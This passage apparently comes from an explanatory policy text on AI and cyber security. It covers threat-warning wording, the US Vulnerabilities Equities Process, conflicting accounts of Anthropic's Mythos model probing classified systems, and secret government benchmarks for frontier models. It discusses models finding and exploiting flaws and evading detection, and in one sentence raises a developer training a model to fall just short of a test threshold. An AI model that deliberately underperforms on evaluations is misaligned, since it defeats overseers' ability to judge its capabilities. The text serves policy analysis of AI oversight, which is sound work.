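5. **Release.** The agency chooses an audience, and the larger the audience, the less it can say.

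In a closed briefing, a minister or a congressional committee can hear most of the evidence and ask questions. But they can't show it to an outside expert or cite it to justify a decision in public. A restricted notice to hospitals and the imaging vendor can describe what to look for. Such notices often carry a Traffic Light Protocol label, a color code for how widely recipients may share the information. The hospitals can act on the notice but may not learn why it is urgent. A public advisory reaches everyone, including the gang, so it might contain only a general warning that criminals are using AI against health care providers.

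Some published assessments, such as the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. This lets the public benefit from secret evidence, but readers can't tell which judgments depend on it.

The wording can change again after release. In May 2025, the UK government declassified an intelligence assessment of AI and cyberattacks. The NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, left out "almost certainly" when he told a conference that it showed AI "is going to increase" both the frequency and intensity of attacks, according to Tech Monitor.

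A change in one phrase can alter how serious an attack seems to policymakers. The FBI's website copy of the ARTEX notice says that a break-in at a backup provider "enabled access to" the systems of more than 2,250 customers. JC Post's reprint, *FBI warning* (2026), says that it resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. The FBI may have revised its text. An official who read only the reprint would know that attackers had tried to get into those systems, but not whether they could.

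### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also put the chance of a gang attacking next week at 50 percent, but with low confidence because the only evidence is one boastful message.

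Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, assigns a range of probabilities to each likelihood term. The UK's probability yardstick, which the NCSC uses in its assessments, does the same.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
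| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "unlikely" that AI will fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. Under these ranges, that means a chance of roughly one in three, but many readers would take the word to mean something closer to "no." The two scales also differ. For example, "realistic possibility" has no exact American equivalent. Such differences complicate joint warnings like the Five Eyes statement of June 2026, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

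A range can still be too wide for a decision. Suppose the hospital can prevent a $1 million loss by taking its imaging server offline for a week, which costs $650,000. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 65 percent. The analysts' estimate of 70 percent would justify it, but "likely" covers both 60 and 70 percent, so a hospital told only that an attack is "likely" can't tell whether to take the server offline.

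Under Directive 203, analysts should not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. If they wrote "we have high confidence that an attack is likely," many readers would take that to mean "an attack is very likely." Separating the two also helps officials decide whether to wait or act. When confidence is low, they can ask for more evidence if waiting would do little harm, but they may have to act on weak evidence if an attack could come within days.

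### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An agency that discovers an unknown flaw faces a conflict of interest. It can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign systems. In the United States, agencies settle this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017:

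1. An agency submits a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known to a secretariat at the NSA, along with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which have five business days to respond if the flaw matters to their work.
3. If they disagree, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and what it is worth for intelligence, police or military work. It also weighs the effects on companies and allies.
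4. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The charter exempts some flaws, including those covered by agreements with foreign partners. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government doesn't publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it chooses to disclose.

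AI that finds flaws in bulk could overwhelm a process that handles them one at a time. In one month of 2026, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws. Suppose the agencies' own AI searches find 3,000 valid flaws a year and the agencies disagree about 10 percent of them, or 300. If the board meets monthly and settles 10 cases each time, it decides 120 a year and leaves 180 waiting. The makers of the affected software would not be told about those 180 flaws, even though nobody had decided to keep them secret.

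Bulk searching also reduces the value of keeping a flaw secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw has an 89 percent chance of staying secret for two years. If rivals running similar models on the same software raised the rate to 40 percent, the chance would fall to 36 percent. The board should therefore ask which model found a flaw and who else can use that model.

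Reviewing flaws separately is also a problem because attackers can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. The FBI warned in December that AI-enabled intruders rapidly chain together small configuration mistakes to gain control. A board that judged each flaw alone could keep three that looked harmless without seeing what an attacker could do by combining them.

Disclosing every flaw by default and reviewing only the exceptions would shrink the board's workload, but it would send thousands of reports to software makers who are already behind on fixes. The government would still have to rank and check the flaws before sending them on.

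### What Mythos did to classified systems

Two accounts of the same secret test became public in June 2026. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

On June 23, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

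The number of systems in which a model finds flaws could be much larger than the number it can break into. Suppose the agencies tested 100 systems and Mythos found flaws in 90 of them on the first day, but later work showed that it could take control of only nine. It would be true that Mythos had found flaws in almost all the systems, but saying that it "broke into almost all" would overstate the number by a factor of ten.

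Both accounts call for caution. Warner named a well-placed source but was passing on a technical result in a brief remark. The official spoke anonymously, so the public can't judge how much that person knew or whether the government wanted to calm people down. The accounts also contradict each other less than they seem to. The official said only that finding the flaws within hours didn't prove Mythos could exploit them as quickly, so it may still have broken into some systems later.

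| Decision | If Mythos took control of the systems | If Mythos only identified flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Classified networks | Isolate the most exposed systems and look for earlier intruders | Confirm the flaws, rank them and fix the worst first |
| Access to the model | Restrict it tightly until the networks are safer | Give more government defenders access |
| Warnings to companies | Warn at once those that rely on similar defenses | Warn those whose products contain confirmed flaws |
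| Next test | Add active defenders and see whether they can stop it | See how many of the flaws it can exploit, and how long that takes |

If a model can get into a classified network in hours, the most urgent task is to search for earlier intruders, because a foreign intelligence service with skilled people and more time may already have got in. A list of unconfirmed flaws would also be a reason to check for intruders, but it would not justify shutting down systems that soldiers and analysts depend on.

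On either reading, the agencies should fix the confirmed flaws and run an older model and a human team against the same systems to see how much Mythos adds. For flaws in commercial products, the government also has to decide whether to tell the makers, since companies and hospitals may be running the same software.

Lawmakers with security clearances could resolve much of the dispute in a closed briefing by asking for a few facts:

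- how many systems the agencies tested, and how many the model took control of
- whether it started outside the network or already had access
- whether it had the software's source code or help from experts
- whether anyone was defending the systems
- how long each success took

The government could probably publish some of the answers without naming a system or describing a flaw. The public would learn far more from a statement that the model "took control of 9 of 100 systems, starting with an ordinary user's account" than it did from either report, though even that might help an adversary judge how well the networks are defended.

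## Classified benchmarks: who sets a secret test and who checks it

A classified benchmark is a test that a government protects as a national security secret, so only people with a security clearance and an official reason can see it. The US agencies' trial of Mythos on classified systems was a single exercise. In June 2026, the president ordered a permanent classified test to decide which new models the government should examine before release.

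Many unclassified tests are also private. Scale AI doesn't publish its questions, and Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform grades models on data developers can't get elsewhere. The owner of a private test can show it to any expert it trusts, but an expert needs a security clearance to check a classified test, and anyone who leaks one may go to prison.

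### Which parts can be secret

Suppose an agency tests whether models can take over a copy of the hospital's network. It could keep any of five things secret:

| Part | Example | Reason to hide it | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The copied network and its flaws | Developers could train on them, and attackers could use the flaws | Check that the tasks work |
| Scoring | Full marks only for reaching patient records | Developers could train for the marks | Tell what a score means |
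| Threshold | Three successes in ten attempts | It hints at what officials fear | Predict which models are covered |
| Results | Six successes in ten attempts | They show thieves which model to steal | Judge whether a restriction is justified |
| List of models tested | Two unreleased models | It reveals companies' plans | See which models nobody tested |

People who argue about "the secret test" are often thinking of different pieces of information. A good reason to keep a hospital's security flaws secret doesn't justify hiding how many models the agency tested.

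### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put three departments in charge of the new test: Treasury, Defense (which the order calls War) acting through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order settled a dispute from the month before, when spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

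The departments had 60 days to set up this process:

1. They develop a classified way to measure models' advanced cyber abilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
2. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA's director and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
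5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The wording of the second step is ambiguous. Under a strict reading, the director determines only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides whether each model meets it. The difference may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets the threshold on a secret test largely decides which models meet it.

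The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start, so if a developer gives the government a covered model on March 1, partners might get it on March 31 and everyone else weeks or months later. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

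The last clause of Section 3 says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A clause near the end of the order says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore can't use the order itself to challenge the decision.

### How voluntary the process is

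The no-licensing clause was partly a legal necessity. The legal journal Just Security argues that a licensing system would have legally required either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. Formally, then, a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that this could leave gaps in coverage.

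A&O Shearman advised developers that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. Events soon supported this view. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

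The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only." The claim is plausible but hard to prove, because no developer is publicly known to have refused and been punished for it.

The most recent evidence is VandeHei's December 6 report that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," and likens the process to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers agreed freely or whether one of the models was GPT-6.1, which OpenAI pulled in September after security worries.

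### What the government has disclosed

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the White House's AI framework was complete but declined to describe it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The official reportedly added that the White House would not share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

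The next day, officials met with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was unclear whether they were discussing a final text or a draft, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. That would go well beyond the order, which provides for government access only to covered models.

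Public results from the government's civilian testers have become scarcer too. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a comparison that CAISI published earlier of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. But CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, so any such instruction had exceptions, at least for a Chinese model.

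### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group seeks the framework's text, the terms for participants, their identities, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the program, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asks about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order called for.

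The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly," according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list of them:

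| Records withheld | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 emails and letters that tell AI companies which partners may have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The framework's date on this list supports the official's claim that it was finished by the August 1 deadline. The emails show that the government was approving partners more than a month before the framework existed, and that it sent more than two such emails a week on average. They don't show how many models or partners were involved.

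The government gave several grounds for withholding the framework, including the exemption for national security information. That exemption covers only properly classified material, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or some passages may be classified. For the emails, the government also argued that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. If so, a rural hospital that isn't already an AI company's customer may have little chance of being chosen, even though the order names rural hospitals among the operators that agencies should help.

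Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for a classified benchmark has three premises, and they support different amounts of secrecy.

**Published tasks end up in training data**, so a model can pass by remembering the answers. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did much better on ExploitBench than on newer flaws. The risk justifies keeping tasks private, but Scale AI does that without classifying them. Even if tasks are secret, the developer may be able to read them in its logs when the NSA tests a model on the developer's servers. To prevent this, the NSA has to run the model itself or trust the developer not to look.

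The best reason to classify a test is that publishing realistic tasks can reveal real weaknesses. If a task uses an unfixed flaw in the hospital's imaging program, publishing the task also publishes the flaw. If it copies a military network, publishing it shows an enemy how that network is built. A private company's promise of confidentiality would be a poor substitute for classification. But the argument for secrecy covers only the details of the tasks, and for commercial software it no longer applies once users have installed the fix. An agency that builds its test from unfixed flaws also has a reason to leave them unfixed, because it loses a task each time one is fixed. The board that reviews secret vulnerabilities should therefore treat a flaw kept for testing like one kept for spying.

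**Adversaries can learn from a threshold what officials fear.** Suppose a model is covered once it can take over a certain kind of network within six hours. An adversary might infer that defenders need about six hours to respond. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train its model to stop just short of it. However, OpenAI and other companies already publish their thresholds in general terms, and adversaries can already guess that the NSA worries about zero-days. These risks are a reason to hide the exact number, but not the kind of ability it refers to.

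None of the three explains why the rules for taking part should be secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works," according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. The second reason is weak, because agencies routinely publish drafts, as CAISI did in November with its guidance on uplift.

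### The case against secrecy

The most practical objection to a classified benchmark is that nobody catches its errors. Terminal-Bench found many broken tasks in other benchmarks, even though outsiders could inspect them. Suppose a classified test has a threshold of 80 percent and 100 tasks, 15 of which are impossible because of mistakes. A model that solves 90 percent of the other 85 would score about 77 percent, so the NSA would not treat it as covered. With the broken tasks removed, it would score 90 percent.

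The NSA can have its own staff look for such mistakes. The order requires the NSA's director to consult other agencies, but it doesn't require those agencies to repeat any of the tests. VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test top models. If that is true, there is good reason to have the NSA run the tests, but the agencies it consults are poorly placed to find its mistakes.

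Developers can't prepare for a threshold they don't know. A company might plan a launch and then learn that its model is covered and the launch has to wait. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask early and letting the government share its assessments "as appropriate." That works best for large companies that already deal with the government, since a small developer might not know whom to ask. Protect Democracy argues that excluded companies can't know why they were left out or what they are missing.

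The public also can't judge whether a restriction is justified. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that the government could suspend American developers' main products under criteria the public had never seen. Elected representatives can check restrictions on the public's behalf in closed briefings, but only if they are shown the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote one of the main AI bills in Congress, called it disappointing that the White House had blocked the framework's public release, according to The Daily Signal. Even a well-briefed member can't take a suspicious result to an outside specialist who lacks a clearance.

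The last objection is that the NSA is likely to be both an examiner of these models and a customer for them. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and during the 30 days it could have a new hacking tool that almost nobody else has. Defense One (2026) reports that in May, Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools. Three days after signing the order, the president issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

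This conflict of interest could bias the NSA's threshold in either direction. The agency might set it low to get early access to more models, or high to stay on good terms with its suppliers. Its offensive work also makes it a good examiner, because people who break into well-defended networks know what a model would need to do to break in. The order allows developers' access agreements to limit how the government uses a model, which could bar the agency from using it for spying during the test. The framework's seven secret pages might include such a limit.

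### Outside assessors and published criteria

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on science policy, proposed two changes that would leave the benchmark classified.

The federation's first proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that do long-term work for the government. They have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them.

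The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts with the department. Time may be the bigger problem, since an assessor that took ten days to repeat the tests on each model would use up a third of the government's 30 days unless it and the government tested at the same time.

Checking the benchmark itself before anyone relies on it would take much less work. In the example with 15 broken tasks among 100, an assessor who examined 20 tasks at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one broken task, which would be enough to show that the whole set needed a review.

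The proposal is weaker on independence. The centers are independent of developers, but the Defense Department pays for much of their work, and the NSA is part of that department. The federation counts the centers' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, which they are, but an assessor that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to criticize its sponsor's test. Also sending its findings to the congressional intelligence committees would make a critical report harder to suppress.

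The second proposal would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. The federation objects that without criteria, nobody can assess whether an organization qualifies. The criteria for a hospital network might require that it runs emergency care, has staff who can act on a vulnerability report and can keep a model's login details safe. A network that failed the last requirement would then know what to improve.

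Fraudulent applicants could also use published criteria to learn what to fake, and attackers could use them to guess which organizations have powerful models. These risks seem small, because OpenAI already publishes the conditions for its own access program, and the criteria could be published without naming any partner.

### How the UK does it

The UK divides the roles differently. AISI, part of a civilian department, runs the tests and publishes many of the results. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives advice, including on the design of the Zero Energy range.

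AISI then published the number of runs, their cost and the range's flaws, including the router mistake that let models skip the initial break-in. Readers could therefore see that a perfect score did not mean the model could break into a well-run company from the internet. An official who received only the score from a classified test might have concluded that the model could.

The comparison has limits. Zero Energy imitates a fictional company, so AISI had few real secrets to protect. Its results also don't decide which models the government treats as covered, so developers gain less by training for the test. The UK has given the intelligence agency a smaller role and let a civilian body publish the outcome, but the conflict of interest remains because the NCSC's parent agency also conducts offensive operations.

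AISI's work could still depend on the American framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently does not always prevent this, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in November.

### What could be published without revealing the test

An agency could release all of the following without describing a single task:

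- **Types of task.** It could say that half the tasks involve taking over a network, a third involve writing exploits and the rest involve avoiding detection. The categories should be broad, because a detailed list would also show what the agency doesn't test.
- **Sample sizes.** Suppose the threshold is 70 percent and a model scores 80. With 25 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 59 to 93 percent, so the model's true ability could be below the line. With 400 tasks, it runs from 76 to 84. The number of tasks gives nothing away about their content.
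- **Error rates.** The agency could report how often the test flags old models that everyone considers harmless, and how often two runs on the same model lead to different decisions. It can't say much about how often the test misses dangerous models, because there are too few known ones.
- **Conditions.** These include the token budget, whether safeguards were off and whether anyone was defending the network.
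- **An outside reviewer's findings.** The public should learn who the reviewer was, how many tasks the reviewer examined, how many were broken and whether the agency fixed them.
- **Counts of models.** Once a year, the agency could say how many models it tested, how many it found to be covered and how many releases it delayed. It could name the models after their release.

Exact scores need more care, because together with the list of covered models they can reveal the threshold. If a model that scores 66 is covered and one that scores 64 is not, the threshold must lie between those scores. The agency could avoid this by reporting only whether a model was clearly below the threshold, close to it or clearly above it.

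The agency could also publish old tasks once it has replaced them and users have fixed the flaws. Outsiders would then find some mistakes years late, but they could judge whether the agency builds good tests. The government already publishes how many vulnerabilities it discloses to software makers each year, though the process behind that figure is equally secret. A similar count for AI models would show what share VandeHei's "several" represents, which could be three out of fifty or three out of four.
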